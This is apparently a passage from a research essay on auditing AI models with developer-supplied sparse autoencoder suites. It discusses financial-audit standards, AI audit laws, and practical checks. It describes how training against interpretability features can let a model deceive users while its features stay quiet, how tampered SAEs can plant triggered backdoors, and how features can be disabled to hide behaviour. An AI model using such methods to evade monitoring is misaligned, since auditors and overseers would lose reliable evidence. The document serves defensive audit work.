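This is good for users, but it makes a low score on the Chinese feature weaker evidence for an auditor. A feature's raw score is a weighted sum of the numbers in the activation, so it measures the activation along a single direction. An activation with 4,096 numbers has 4,095 other independent directions. The model can reduce the penalty equally well by no longer preparing to write Chinese or by storing that preparation along a direction the feature doesn't measure, where later layers can learn to read it.

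With code-switching, the rest of the loss favours actually removing stray Chinese, because the target answers contain none. The Qwen team also measured the answers and found that they had improved. But a developer might penalise a feature for deceiving users while another part of training rewarded answers that users liked, including some deceptive ones. The model could do well on both by deceiving users without activating the feature. The team reports rates of code-switching and scores for general ability, which can't show whether any information moved to another direction.

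A penalised feature also drops off the auditor's list before its score reaches zero. Qwen-Scope's SAEs keep only the 50 or 100 highest scores at each token, and a Chinese-language feature at its average score for English text would rarely be among them.

Training on the features can make an audit much less informative. In the earlier example, the suite revealed a hidden behaviour 40% of the time, and finding nothing lowered the behaviour's probability from 10% to about 7%. If training on the features reduces that 40% to 10%, finding nothing lowers the probability only to about 9.5%, so it gives almost no evidence that the behaviour is absent. A lead would raise the probability to 18% instead of 47%, although the auditor could still test it.

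The Qwen team's method for reducing endless repetition, in which a model gets stuck repeating itself, should do less damage to an audit. The features involved were also active when the model repeated text for a good reason, such as a user's request. Penalising them could have harmed this normal ability, so the team used them to produce bad examples for reinforcement learning, in which a model writes several answers to a question and training makes the better ones more likely. Models seldom get stuck during this process, so training has few chances to discourage it. The team therefore amplified the repetition features in one answer of each group, which tended to make the model repeat itself, and training then penalised that answer.

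In all three Qwen3 models, repetition then fell much further than under ordinary reinforcement learning. This method penalises the text the model writes, so hiding repetition from the features does not reduce the penalty.

A developer can also use SAE features to create training data. The Qwen team selected safety-related features in an SAE for Qwen3-8B and generated training examples to activate them, covering 99.74% of the selected features. When the team replaced half of the 8,000 ordinary safety examples in a training mixture with generated ones, accuracy on a safety test rose from 71.75% to 77.75%. The whole gain came from the model refusing fewer harmless requests. Harmful requests succeeded slightly more often, 24% of the time instead of 22%. An auditor who used the same features to choose test prompts would be testing the model on the subjects it had been trained on.

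The team ran these methods as experiments on test models, which isn't evidence that Alibaba trained its released models in the same way. But it lists both auditing and training among the future uses it recommends for SAEs, and a developer who used one suite for both would weaken the audit. Auditors should ask whether the developer used the suite to train the target model and, if so, which of the suite's features it used. A developer could reduce the conflict by reserving some SAEs for audits and not using them to train the model.

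### Altered files

In October 2026, Ahlers and colleagues showed that an altered SAE can keep near-normal quality scores while changing the behaviour of the model it is inserted into. They made the altered SAEs themselves for the experiment, so this was not a real case of tampering. A lack of reported cases would be only weak reassurance, because an altered SAE with ordinary scores would raise little suspicion.

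People other than the maker could also alter a suite. Alibaba distributes Qwen-Scope through the download sites Hugging Face and ModelScope, and anyone can upload a copy of a public suite elsewhere, perhaps converted for different software. An auditor can compare a copy with the maker's original, but this doesn't help if the maker altered the original.

Tampering is harder to notice when copies of an SAE already differ for innocent reasons. In the sandbagging study, the downloaded and online versions of Goodfire's SAE agreed on only 50 to 80% of the strongest features. If that much disagreement is normal, an auditor could easily mistake a small alteration for a harmless difference.

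### The case for trusting the developer's suite

The main argument for trust is that outsiders can check a suite for an open-weight model. Ma and colleagues, for example, tested features in Gemma Scope 2, and Ahlers and colleagues measured how well three suites worked as released. Those studies tested quality, but outsiders can't tell from a model's weights which SAEs the developer left unpublished or whether it trained the model on their features. With a closed model, outsiders can't run even the quality tests.

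Concern for its reputation also strongly deters a developer from tampering, because a published file stays available and somebody could expose the alteration years later. A company the size of Google or Alibaba would be unlikely to take that risk. Reputation does much less to prevent selective publication, since the developer can give an innocent explanation for any gap in the suite. A company that fears a scandal also has a reason to prefer an audit that finds nothing.

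There is some evidence of good faith. Both Gemma Scope papers discuss the limits of their SAEs, and the Qwen team published its training methods. Developers who wanted only to impress auditors would probably have left all of this out.

Another argument is that the developer knows the model best. It can train SAEs on text like the model's own training data, which an outsider usually can't obtain. But results so far don't show a clear advantage. Of the three suites that Ahlers and colleagues measured, Alibaba's had the lowest loss recovered even though Alibaba made the model, and Google's may have done well on programming partly because Google trained it on the chat model. A developer could also use its knowledge of the model to leave out the layers where a behaviour is easiest to see.

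Finally, an auditor who rejects the developer's suite often has no other SAEs to use. Outside developers have covered only a few layers of Gemma 4, and an auditor of a Gemma 3 or Qwen3.5 model would probably struggle to find an independent suite that covers every layer. But the auditor could still use other methods, and in AuditBench the best prompting method found far more of the planted behaviours than SAEs did.

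A developer's suite is still worth trying, because the developer has no reason to add features that make its own model look bad. A suspicious feature in Google's suite is therefore at least as credible as the same feature in a third party's. If the suite shows nothing suspicious, that is the result the developer wanted, so the auditor needs other evidence to support it.

### How financial auditors treat evidence from the company

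Financial auditors face the same problem, because much of their evidence comes from the company under audit. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the rules for audits of listed companies, including the standard on evidence, *AS 1105*. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) issues the International Standards on Auditing (ISAs), and national regulators publish their own editions. The Financial Reporting Council (FRC) publishes the British edition of the evidence standard, *ISA (UK and Ireland) 500* (2014).

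These standards concern financial statements, so they don't bind AI auditors. They are still useful because accountants have had to work out how to handle evidence from an interested party. Accountants consider such evidence, but test it before relying on it.

Under the PCAOB standard, evidence is generally more reliable if it comes from a knowledgeable source outside the company. Google DeepMind knows Gemma well but is part of Google, while Goodfire is independent of Meta but had to learn about Llama from the outside. Evidence the auditor obtains directly is also more reliable than indirect evidence. An auditor who runs an open-weight model obtains its activations directly and depends on the suite only to translate them into features.

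The FRC edition of ISA 500 describes a similar case, in which an auditor checks a company's revenue by multiplying its recorded sales volumes by its standard prices. The result is only as reliable as the price list and the sales records. A developer's suite is like the price list because the auditor uses it to turn one kind of information into another.

A financial auditor can check whether a company has exaggerated its debts to suppliers by examining the debts it has recorded. To check whether it has hidden any, the auditor has to look elsewhere, for example at unpaid invoices, later payments and suppliers' statements. Similarly, an auditor can't find a feature that is missing from a developer's suite by searching the suite. The auditor needs evidence from outside it, such as the model's answers or the part of its activations that the SAE fails to reconstruct.

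The table applies the main requirements to a developer's suite. The first four cover information from the company, and the other five cover the work of a company's specialist, such as a valuer or an actuary.

| What a financial auditor does | The equivalent for a suite | Can an outsider do it now? |
|---|---|---|
| Tests whether the company's information is accurate | Recompute the published scores and try the labels on new text | Yes, if the model's weights are public |
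| Tests whether it is complete, or tests the company's controls over it | Find out which layers, features and SAEs the developer left out | No, this needs the developer's records |
| Judges whether it is precise and detailed enough | Ask whether the features are specific enough to show the behaviour in question | Partly, by planting behaviours in a copy of the model |
| Tests whether the company changed electronic information that it received from others | Compare the public prompts behind Gemma Scope 2's chat SAEs with the originals | Only if Google shares the copy it used |
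| Assesses the specialist's skill | Look at the SAE team's earlier work | Yes |
| Assesses whether the company can influence the specialist | Find out who employs the SAE team | Yes, and Google and Alibaba can |
| Tests the data that the specialist used | Inspect the text behind the SAEs | No for both companies, apart from the public prompts |
| Evaluates the specialist's main assumptions | Ask whether the dictionary size, the number of active features and any discarded activations suit an audit | Partly |
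| Evaluates the specialist's methods | Compare the training recipe with accepted practice | Partly, since Alibaba omits some settings |

An outsider can test a suite's accuracy fairly well but can hardly test its completeness, and a selective developer would take advantage of that. Precision is also a problem. The FRC edition warns that a company's performance measures may not be precise enough to detect material misstatements. Loss recovered has the same weakness when the behaviour is rare.

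Three other rules from the PCAOB standard would be useful in an AI audit. More evidence of the same type doesn't make up for poor quality, so an auditor who doubts one SAE in a suite gains little by consulting hundreds more from the same maker. Asking company staff questions isn't enough by itself to support a conclusion about a control, which suggests an auditor shouldn't simply accept a developer's word that it never trained a model on the suite's features. If two sources disagree, the auditor has to resolve the disagreement. An auditor who finds through prompting that a model flatters users, but finds no sign of it with the suite, shouldn't just report both results.

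Financial auditors examine a specialist's work more closely when their conclusion depends more on it, when a serious error is more likely, when the specialist is less skilled, or when the company has more influence over the specialist. By the same reasoning, an auditor who uses an SAE suite only to suggest questions can test it lightly. An auditor who wants to report that a model has no hidden aims, mainly because they found none with the suite, would have to test it far more thoroughly.

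The PCAOB adopted these rules on company specialists in December 2018 because auditors who don't properly evaluate a specialist's work may miss a serious misstatement. According to the accounting firm RSM, PCAOB staff still reported that some auditors put the specialist's report in the audit file and did nothing more to evaluate it. Someone auditing an AI model who quotes a suite's published scores without recomputing any would make the same mistake.

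The rules on specialists don't cover information technology experts, so they probably wouldn't cover an SAE team even in a financial audit. They apply to suites only by analogy.

#### Who counts as independent

Financial auditors have detailed rules about experts' conflicts of interest. The FRC edition lists several threats to an expert's objectivity, including self-interest, advocacy for the company, reviewing one's own work and intimidation. An expert employed by the company can't ordinarily be considered more objective than its other employees. Google DeepMind's SAE team works for the company whose model it studies, so self-interest is an obvious threat. Any member who also helped to build the model would be reviewing their own work too.

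Goodfire has a different conflict of interest, because it sells tools based on its SAEs. An auditor should worry more about its labels exaggerating how meaningful features are than about Goodfire hiding something about Llama.

The maker's relationship to the audited company also matters. The PCAOB's *Considerations for Audit Firms Using the Work of Specialists* (2025) distinguishes specialists who work for the company from those the auditor employs or hires, and applies different standards to each. The Irish edition of the international standard, IAASA's *ISA (Ireland) 500* (2023), has a further category for outside organisations whose information suits a broad range of users. Goodfire would fit this category reasonably well. If Meta had hired Goodfire to make the SAE to help prepare Meta's own accounts of the model, Goodfire would be closer to a company's expert, which this category excludes.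 The auditor would then have to examine Goodfire's relationship with Meta more closely, even if the file were identical.

ISA 620 covers experts whom the auditor brings in. The IAASB (2026) amended it in January to match a new part of the accountants' ethics code. Under the published text, an auditor can't use such an expert if the threats to the expert's objectivity can't be reduced to an acceptable level. If an auditor of a Gemma model asked Google DeepMind's SAE team to be the auditor's expert, the team's employment by Google would probably rule it out. The auditor could still use the team's SAEs, but as evidence from the company.

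ISA 500 may soon change. The IAASB is accepting comments on its *Proposed International Standard on Auditing 500 (Revised)* (2026) until 15 December 2026 and aims to finish the final version in the last quarter of 2027, according to its *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026). The proposed changes respond to the growing use of technology in business and auditing, and include a new definition of audit evidence, according to the IAASB's *Proposed Revisions for Audit Evidence & Risk Response*.

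### What AI audit rules require

Rules for auditing AI are much newer, and they focus on what developers must document and who may audit them. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, compared the evidence such rules accept with the access independent evaluators get. Their cases include Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act, which sets duties for developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and SB 53, California's law on frontier AI. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary guide to meeting the Article 55 duties.

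For both laws, Seth and Sankarapu concluded that the accepted evidence consists mainly of behavioural tests of the model and documents from the company. On this reading, a developer can meet the rules without any SAE evidence, so it doesn't matter who made the SAEs. Article 14 of the AI Act does require the people who oversee certain systems to be able to interpret the systems' output correctly, but Seth and Sankarapu note that it doesn't specify how anyone should verify this.

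They call a safety claim fragile if an independent party can't reproduce the check, or if the evidence is of the wrong kind to support the claim. Suppose a developer says its own suite shows no sign of a hidden aim in its model. If the model and suite are public, anyone can repeat the search, but the claim is still fragile because searching an incomplete dictionary can't establish that something is absent.

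Seth and Sankarapu want evaluators to have enough access to train simple classifiers on a model's activations, run experiments that replace activations, and compare the model before and after training. An auditor can train the classifiers without any SAEs, including the developer's. Comparing versions could help show whether training on SAE features moved information elsewhere, but the auditor would depend on the developer to provide the earlier version. Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge in their position paper that methods for studying a model's internals aren't yet mature enough to verify claims of this kind.

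Two proposals on auditor independence are relevant to tools supplied by the audited company. Under Ghanem and Al-Bander's scheme, an audit gets a lower grade if it shares technical components with the audited system, and *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that auditors choose their own methods. Neither is legally binding.

Illinois has gone further than other American states by making independent audits compulsory. The governor signed the law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). From January 2028, companies with annual revenue above $500 million that develop models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations must hire an independent auditor every year. The open models that have public suites were probably trained with fewer operations than that.

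The law firm Latham & Watkins reports that the Illinois law restricts financial interests between auditor and developer, forbids pay that depends on the audit's result and gives the auditor access to all reasonably necessary materials. Levi and colleagues mention no rule in their summary on tools that the developer supplies. Such a rule may rarely matter, because the auditor checks whether the company obeys the law. According to DLA Piper (2026), the audit covers the part of the law on frontier AI frameworks, the documents in which developers explain how they manage catastrophic risks. An SAE suite would matter if a framework relied on one, for example by treating a search of SAE features as a test for hidden aims.

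Two provisions could help an auditor in that situation. The first requires the auditor to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", which in accounting include testing the company's information before relying on it. Nobody knows yet whether Illinois will apply the phrase to a suite. The second, the right of access, could matter more. An auditor judging a developer's SAE evidence could ask for the text the SAEs were trained on, any SAEs the company kept back and a list of the features it used in training the model.

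## What can an auditor check without training a second suite?

Auditing standards require tests of a company's evidence, but none covers how to test a suite of SAEs. The table lists seven checks an auditor can run without training a second suite, roughly in order of the effort they take. All but the first need the target model's activations, so an auditor of a closed model could run them only with the developer's help.

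| Check | What it needs | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provenance | The maker's original files, hashes or signatures, a training record | A swapped or damaged copy, an SAE for the wrong model | Anything the maker did on purpose |
| Fidelity on the auditor's text | A few million tokens of text | Wrong files, loading errors, a poor fit to the target | Missing rare features, small alterations |
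| Behaviour with the SAE inserted | Several hundred varied prompts | An SAE that changes what the model writes | Triggers the auditor doesn't try, disabled features |
| Fresh labels | Two language models and text the maker didn't choose | Wrong or vague labels | Missing features, very rare features |
| Suppression and amplification | Prompts that show the behaviour, matched control features | Features that accompany a behaviour without causing it | Behaviours spread over many features |
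| Planted behaviours | Training runs on copies of the target, a colleague who doesn't know the answers | A suite that is too insensitive for the audit | Behaviours unlike the planted ones |
| Reading the remainder | Suspicious and ordinary prompts, perhaps one small extra SAE | Information the SAE drops, including removed features | Layers without an SAE |

### Where the files came from

A hash is a short string of characters that a program computes from a file. Changing any part of the file changes the hash, so two people who get the same hash almost certainly have the same file. A digital signature also shows that someone with the maker's private key signed the file.

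Ahlers and colleagues recommend that makers publish hashes, signatures and detailed training records with their SAEs. The model card by McDougall and colleagues for the Gemma 3 4B chat SAEs mentions neither a hash nor a signature. An auditor can still compute hashes of the downloaded files and print them in the audit report, so readers know which files the results apply to. Alibaba distributes Qwen-Scope through two sites, so an auditor can download both copies and compare them. Any difference would need an explanation, though matching copies show only that both sites hold the same file.

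A useful training record would list the exact model, the layer, the training text, the number of tokens and any features the developer removed. In practice, the auditor often gets a small configuration file. Gemma Scope 2 includes one with each SAE, which lists its exact L0. SAELens downloads an SAE by its release name and identifier and returns the configuration and the weights. The auditor should also record the SAELens version, because two groups that load the same file differently can get different results.

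None of this protects against a dishonest maker, whose altered files would have a valid hash and signature.

### Fidelity on the auditor's own text

The auditor should first test the scoring code, because a bug there could look like a fault in the suite. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes 37 tests for this purpose. Some use tiny artificial SAEs whose correct scores can be worked out by hand. For example, one SAE has a feature that can never activate, so that feature must score exactly zero.

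The auditor measures L0, FVU and the increase in loss at every layer the audit will use, in two runs. The first run uses text similar to what the developer used, and the results should come close to the published scores. If they don't, the auditor may have the wrong file, the wrong version of the model or a loading error, or the published scores may be wrong. The second run uses the audit's own prompts and the exact target model, including any further training. If the suite does well in the first run and badly in the second, the files are probably fine but unsuited to this audit.

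SAEBench automates these measurements. For each SAE, Ahlers and colleagues used it to measure the loss on 409,600 tokens, and L0 and reconstruction error on about 4.1 million, few enough that repeating the test at many layers is feasible. Their passages were 128 tokens long, so an auditor who plans to read long transcripts should test on longer ones.

Leaving out the special marker that many models expect at the start of every text can ruin the comparison. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) recomputed feature activations for GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, and compared them with the values on Neuronpedia. The median correlation per feature was 0.98 with the marker. It dropped to 0.08 without it because the first word's activation was about 29 times as large as a typical one and accounted for most of the SAE's activity. An auditor who left out the marker might wrongly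 accuse the developer of altering the file.

A high L0 can also be a sign that the audit's prompts are unlike the training text. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) reports that unfamiliar text activates more features and often has a larger reconstruction error. Qwen-Scope uses TopK SAEs, which have a fixed number of active features, so its users have to rely on the error.

Fidelity scores are weak evidence against tampering. Ahlers and colleagues altered SAEs by retraining only the decoder, so that a model with the SAE inserted would add a certain line to the programs it wrote. In the three Gemma SAEs they scored, loss recovered stayed the same or rose slightly, and reconstruction error grew by less than 0.5%. In one Qwen SAE, loss recovered fell from 77% to 60%. An auditor who had a published score for the original SAE would notice that drop, but a developer who altered its own SAE could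 publish the lower figure, which wouldn't look odd because the unaltered Qwen SAEs at other layers also had low scores.

### The model with and without the SAE

Ahlers and colleagues planted a harmless line of code that printed "Hello World", which took at most 250 training examples per SAE. At the median layer, Gemma then added the line to 92% of its programs, and Qwen and Llama added it to 88%. The models never added it with the original SAE or without an SAE.

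An auditor would find this quickly by comparing the text of the model's answers with and without the SAE. Counting the programs that worked would not be enough, because that number barely changed for Gemma and Qwen. Unaltered SAEs also change a model's answers, and Llama Scope broke most of the Llama model's programs. Ordinary reconstruction errors should cause different faults on different prompts, so the auditor should look for faults that recur. If an altered SAE affects 1 in 100 answers, an auditor who tests 300 prompts has a 95% chance of seeing the effect at least once.

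Alterations that depend on a trigger are harder to find. Ahlers and colleagues also trained SAEs to make the model add the line when the prompt gave the year as 2024 but not when it gave 2023. At the best Gemma layer, the model added it in 98.6% of the 2024 prompts and none of the 2023 prompts. The method worked poorly at most layers, and the median Gemma SAE behaved as intended for both years on only 9% of the tasks.

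Ahlers and colleagues suggest that auditors vary details that shouldn't matter, such as metadata and formatting. For example, an auditor could give the model the same task with a different date, user name or file format and check that the substance of its answers stays the same. Ahlers and colleagues didn't test this defence, and a saboteur who knew which details auditors usually vary could choose another trigger.

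This check matters most to auditors who insert the SAE into the model, for example to measure how the model performs with certain features changed. The altered SAEs had the same encoders as the originals, so they would produce the same features for any activation. An auditor who only read the features wouldn't have noticed the alteration, but wouldn't have been misled by it either.

A developer who wanted to mislead that auditor would alter the encoder instead, so that one incriminating feature never activates. The model would behave almost normally with the SAE inserted, so this check would miss the change. The auditor could test for this by measuring, for every feature that never activates, how strongly the model's activations point in its decoder direction. A disabled feature's direction might still match something the model uses, while the direction of a feature that died during training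 probably wouldn't. This test is unproven, and a developer could defeat it by scrambling the decoder direction as well.

### Fresh labels

Labels are the easiest part of a suite to replace. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) has a design that an auditor could copy:

1. Collect two separate sets of articles, each with about 500,000 tokens. Use one for writing labels and the other for testing them.
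2. For each feature, give a language model up to 30 short excerpts that activate it. Ten are the strongest, and the other 20 cover the range from weak to strong. The model writes a one-sentence label.
3. Give a second language model only the label and up to 100 new excerpts, half of which activate the feature. It predicts which ones do.
4. Add up to 50 harder excerpts, which activate a similar feature but not this one. A vague label such as "politics" will do badly on these.
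5. Have the two language models swap roles, so that neither tests its own labels.

The excerpts have at most 33 tokens each, so one feature takes about 6,000 tokens plus instructions. A sample of 300 features takes about 1.8 million tokens, and an SAE with 65,536 features takes about 390 million. Swapping roles doubles these figures.

SAEBench includes a simpler version. According to *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025), the same language model writes and tests the label, and the score is the share of correct predictions.

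Label scores can be high for reasons unrelated to the label. In a common test called fuzzing, the scorer sees a passage with some words marked and decides whether the marked words fit the label. Chen examined fuzzing results on Neuronpedia for 500 features of GPT-2 small. In 91% of the passages that activated a feature, the word that activated it most strongly was exactly in the middle. A rule that ignored the label and answered "yes" whenever the middle word was marked scored 0.98 out of 1. The language models that read the labels scored 0.84. Neuronpedia doesn't store which words were marked, so Chen reconstructed the marks from its code. Under a more cautious assumption about the marks, the rule scored 0.88.

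Chen saw no sign that the language models used the shortcut in the few passages that could settle the question. But because the shortcut exists, a label score of 0.84 could be weak evidence that the label is accurate. The auditor can avoid the problem by cutting passages at random points, so that the strongest word isn't always in the middle, and by repeating the test with the labels shuffled among the features. On passages that Chen cut at random points, a commercial scorer's predictions correlated with the real activations at 0.33 when it had the right labels and 0.01 when it had shuffled ones.

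An auditor also needs to test labels on different passages from those used to write them. Chen found that in delphi, an open-source labelling tool from the research group EleutherAI, the labelling model had already seen 10 of the 50 test examples for every feature.

This test can miss rare features, as other quality checks do. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) follows a protocol that uses 50,000 fragments of 64 tokens and skips any feature active in fewer than 20 of them. This excludes features that activate less than about once in 160,000 tokens. An auditor interested in rare behaviour should add text likely to contain it.

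If nobody can label a feature well, the auditor can first check whether its activations follow any pattern. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) uses intruder detection, in which a scorer tries to pick out the one passage that doesn't activate the feature from several that do. Delphi includes this test.

Finally, the auditor scores the maker's label and the new one on the same passages. If the new label predicts much better, the maker's was careless or deliberately misleading. If both predict equally well, the auditor can't tell from the scores which is right. The two labels for Goodfire's feature 53,054, diplomatic tone and deflection, might well score the same on ordinary passages, because evasive answers are often polite. To tell them apart, the auditor would have to write some passages that are diplomatic but not evasive and others that are evasive but rude.

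### Suppressing and amplifying features

Even an accurate label doesn't show what a feature does in the model. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) gives an example from Gemma 2 9B, which assigned a probability of 0.349 to "Turkish" as the next word after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Guo, Li and Chen ranked features by how closely their activity was related to the model's answers. Suppressing the top feature hardly changed the probability. Suppressing the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, although it changed the activations much less. They chose the example after seeing their results, but it fits the broader pattern they found.

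The test was to predict whether suppressing each feature would raise or lower the probability of the answer. Predictions based on how the feature's activity varied with the answer were right in only 17 to 35% of cases, depending on the model. That is worse than a coin toss, perhaps because this method used only the last token and would often predict no change. Predictions based on the model's gradient were right in 91 to 97% of cases.

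The gradient measures how much an output would change if each number in the activation changed slightly. For feature $i$, with strength $f_i(x)$ and direction $d_i$, the estimated effect of suppression at one token is

$$\Delta F \approx -f_i(x)\; d_i \cdot \nabla F(x)$$

where $F$ is the log-probability of the answer and $\nabla F$ is its gradient. For example, if a feature has a strength of 14.2 and the gradient along its direction is 0.02, suppressing it should lower the log-probability by about 0.28, which reduces the probability by about a quarter. One backward pass through the model gives these estimates for every feature on a prompt. The auditor can use them to decide which features to suppress for real, since the estimate becomes less reliable for large edits.

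Tests of a suite's features need controls. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) compares each feature with three others of similar average activity and takes the majority result. It also uses different passages of text to choose a feature and to judge it. Poor controls make a test too easy. One of the paper's experiments was a weak test because the artificial features used as controls had almost no connection to particular words, while the real features were strongly connected to them.

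Searching a whole dictionary for features linked to a behaviour also produces many false leads. If an auditor tests 65,536 features at the 5% significance level, about 3,300 will pass by chance even if none is relevant. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) notes that neither labelling nor suppression solves this problem. A simple remedy is to divide the 5% threshold by the number of tests, which lowers it to about 1 in 1.3 million. A more common remedy is to pick candidates on one set of prompts and test only those on another.

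When suppressing a feature, the auditor should subtract its contribution from the model's real activation, as Guo and colleagues do, instead of replacing that activation with the SAE's full reconstruction. This keeps the part of the activation that the SAE failed to reconstruct. If the decoder has been altered, only changes to the suppressed feature's direction can then affect the test.

### Planting a behaviour and looking for it

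The checks so far test features that exist in the suite. To learn how often a suite reveals a behaviour that is present, the auditor needs models that are known to have one. If the target is Llama 3.3 70B, Sheshadri and colleagues have published 56 such models, and Goodfire's SAE can be used with them. They also published versions built on Qwen3 14B, but Qwen-Scope doesn't cover that size. For most other targets, the auditor has to plant the behaviours.

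This is far less work than training a suite. The auditor trains an adapter, a small set of extra weights that changes a copy of the model's behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues trained theirs on 6,000 conversations per behaviour, half of which showed the behaviour and half of which were ordinary. Then they trained a second adapter to stop the model confessing. An auditor could do the same in these steps:

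1. Choose behaviours similar to the one the audit is about. An audit for flattery should plant flattery and related habits.
2. Plant each in a separate copy of the target, preferably by several training methods. In AuditBench, agents succeeded in 51% of runs on the easiest type of model and 22% on the hardest, averaged over all tools.
3. Check that each copy really shows its behaviour.
4. Train some copies on ordinary conversations only, to serve as honest controls.
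5. Give all the copies to a colleague who doesn't know which is which, and who uses the suite in the same way as in the real audit.
6. Count how many behaviours the colleague finds, and how many honest copies the colleague accuses.

Planting a behaviour in a model can fail, so an auditor needs to check that the behaviour is present before concluding that a suite missed it. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models against the original model, Qwen3 14B. A model passed if it showed its behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and did so clearly more often than the original. Seven of the 13 passed.

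Auditors also need the honest copies, which the SAE analysis in the sandbagging study lacked. Any further training changes a model's features, and without an honest copy, auditors can't tell which changes are harmless.

A few planted behaviours give only a rough detection rate. If the colleague finds 6 out of 14, the rate is 43%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 18% to 71%. Earlier, a clean result was strong evidence when the suite revealed 90% of hidden behaviours. To show with 95% confidence that a suite has at least that detection rate, the colleague would have to find 29 planted behaviours out of 29, because a suite with a 90% rate would reveal all 29 only about 5% of the time. Showing that a suite performs poorly takes far fewer planted behaviours. If it reveals none of five, its detection rate is very probably below 50%.

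The measured rate is also likely to be too optimistic. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that narrow training of this sort may leave clearer traces than a behaviour that develops gradually. If the developer trained the target with a penalty for activating certain features, a planted behaviour may also be easier to see than a real one, because the auditor's training doesn't include that penalty.

### Reading what the SAE leaves out

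If the developer removed a feature or the SAE never learned it, most of the feature's contribution should end up in the remainder, $r = x - \hat{x}$, where $x$ is the model's activation and $\hat{x}$ is the SAE's reconstruction of it. The auditor can compute $r$ from the suite and the target model, then compare its average on suspicious prompts with its average on ordinary ones.

Suppose the SAE's usual error at each token has a length of 10 and points in a random direction, and a removed feature adds 3 units in one fixed direction. At a single token, the feature is hard to spot without knowing its direction. Averaging over 100 suspicious tokens shrinks the random errors to a length of about 1 but leaves the feature's 3 units. Real errors aren't random, so the signal would be less clear than in this example. The auditor can then look up which words have vectors close to the averaged direction,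 as Cywiński and colleagues did with features.

Wu and Che show that the remainder can reveal planted behaviours. They used a dictionary shared by four models to reconstruct a fifth. In two such target models, they planted three objectives, such as promoting an invented dessert brand. They then trained a small SAE on the remainder, using a few hundred transcripts, and ranked its features by how much more active each was on the suspicious prompts. A feature for the planted objective ranked first in all six runs. On one of the two targets, they also trained an ordinary SAE of the same size, and its best relevant feature ranked 12th.

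They confirmed the finding by suppressing the top six features, which reduced the planted behaviour from 100% of answers to 0%. Answers to unrelated prompts were unaffected, although Wu and Che say that such edits can make answers generic.

This is encouraging, but the method may work less well with a downloaded suite. The dictionary in that study came from other companies' models, so anything peculiar to the target ended up in the remainder. A suite trained on the target itself may already reconstruct the suspicious behaviour, spread over features with harmless-sounding labels. The method should therefore work best when the target has had further training since the developer built the suite. The study also used prompts known to trigger the planted objectives, which an auditor often lacks. Finally, an auditor can't compute the remainder at a layer for which the developer published no SAE.

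### How many features to check

Relabelling every feature is expensive, so an auditor will usually check a random sample. If a fraction $p$ of the features are faulty, the chance that $n$ random ones are all sound is $(1-p)^n$. The auditor can rule out, with 95% confidence, any fault rate that would make this chance less than 5%. The highest rate that remains possible is

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

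For an SAE with 65,536 features, a sample without faults gives these limits:

| Features checked | Highest likely fault rate | Faulty features that could remain | Chance that the sample includes one particular feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 4.9% | about 3,200 | 0.09% |
| 300 | 1.0% | about 650 | 0.46% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | about 65 | 4.6% |

Even an honest developer's suite will have some bad labels, so a sample without any is unlikely. If 10% of labels are bad, the chance of finding none in a sample of 60 is about 1 in 560. The auditor should expect some bad labels and estimate their rate. For example, if 30 of 300 sampled labels are bad, the true rate is probably between about 7% and 14%, which the auditor can compare with the rate the developer reported.

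Random samples are good at finding careless mistakes because these tend to affect many features. Suppose a developer mislabeled every feature in one layer of a 60-layer suite. A random sample of 300 features from the suite would include about five from that layer, and the chance of including none is less than 1%. The auditor should therefore spread the sample over all the layers instead of taking 300 features from one.

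A random sample is very unlikely to include a single feature that a developer has disabled or mislabelled to hide something. A sample of 300 of the 65,536 features would have less than a 0.5% chance of including it, and the auditor would need to check about 62,000 to have a 95% chance.

An auditor who suspects the developer of dishonesty should check the features it would have had reason to alter. These include the most active features on prompts that might provoke the suspected behaviour, features with vague or flattering labels that activate on those prompts, and features that never activate. The auditor can also measure every feature's activity rate and compare it with the published figure, which doesn't require sampling features or reading examples.

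An auditor can't use targeted checks to estimate how many features are faulty overall, because the chosen features aren't typical. Targeted checks also depend on the auditor guessing what the maker might hide, and a maker who knew what auditors usually check could hide something else. The auditor should keep the list of checks private, and should record the hashes of the files before drawing the random sample, so that the maker can't repair the sampled features.

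## What would independent retraining take?

An auditor who doubts the developer's SAEs can train new ones on the target model. Checking part of a suite takes far less compute than Google reports for its two Gemma suites, which covered whole model families many times over. Repeating that full effort would probably require a data centre.

### What the big suites cost

For the first Gemma Scope, Lieberum and colleagues used more than 20% of the compute that trained GPT-3 and saved about 20 pebibytes (22.5 petabytes) of activations to disk. Google DeepMind (2024) puts the compute at about 15% of what it took to train Gemma 2 9B, leaving out one part of that model's training. The two figures agree if Gemma 2 9B took about a third more compute than GPT-3. For Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues stored about 110 petabytes, roughly five times as much, and trained over a trillion parameters.

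By a rough calculation, nearly all the compute went into training the SAEs, because Google released over 2,000 of them and trained most on 8 billion tokens each. Running a model on one token takes about two operations per parameter, so running Gemma 2 9B on 8 billion tokens takes about 1.5 × 10²⁰ operations. That is well under 1% of the total, which was about 6 × 10²², or a fifth of the roughly 3 × 10²³ used to train GPT-3. On eight of Google's TPU v3 chips, one training step of 4,096 tokens for an SAE with about 131,000 features took 45 milliseconds. At that speed, training one such SAE on 8 billion tokens takes about a day.

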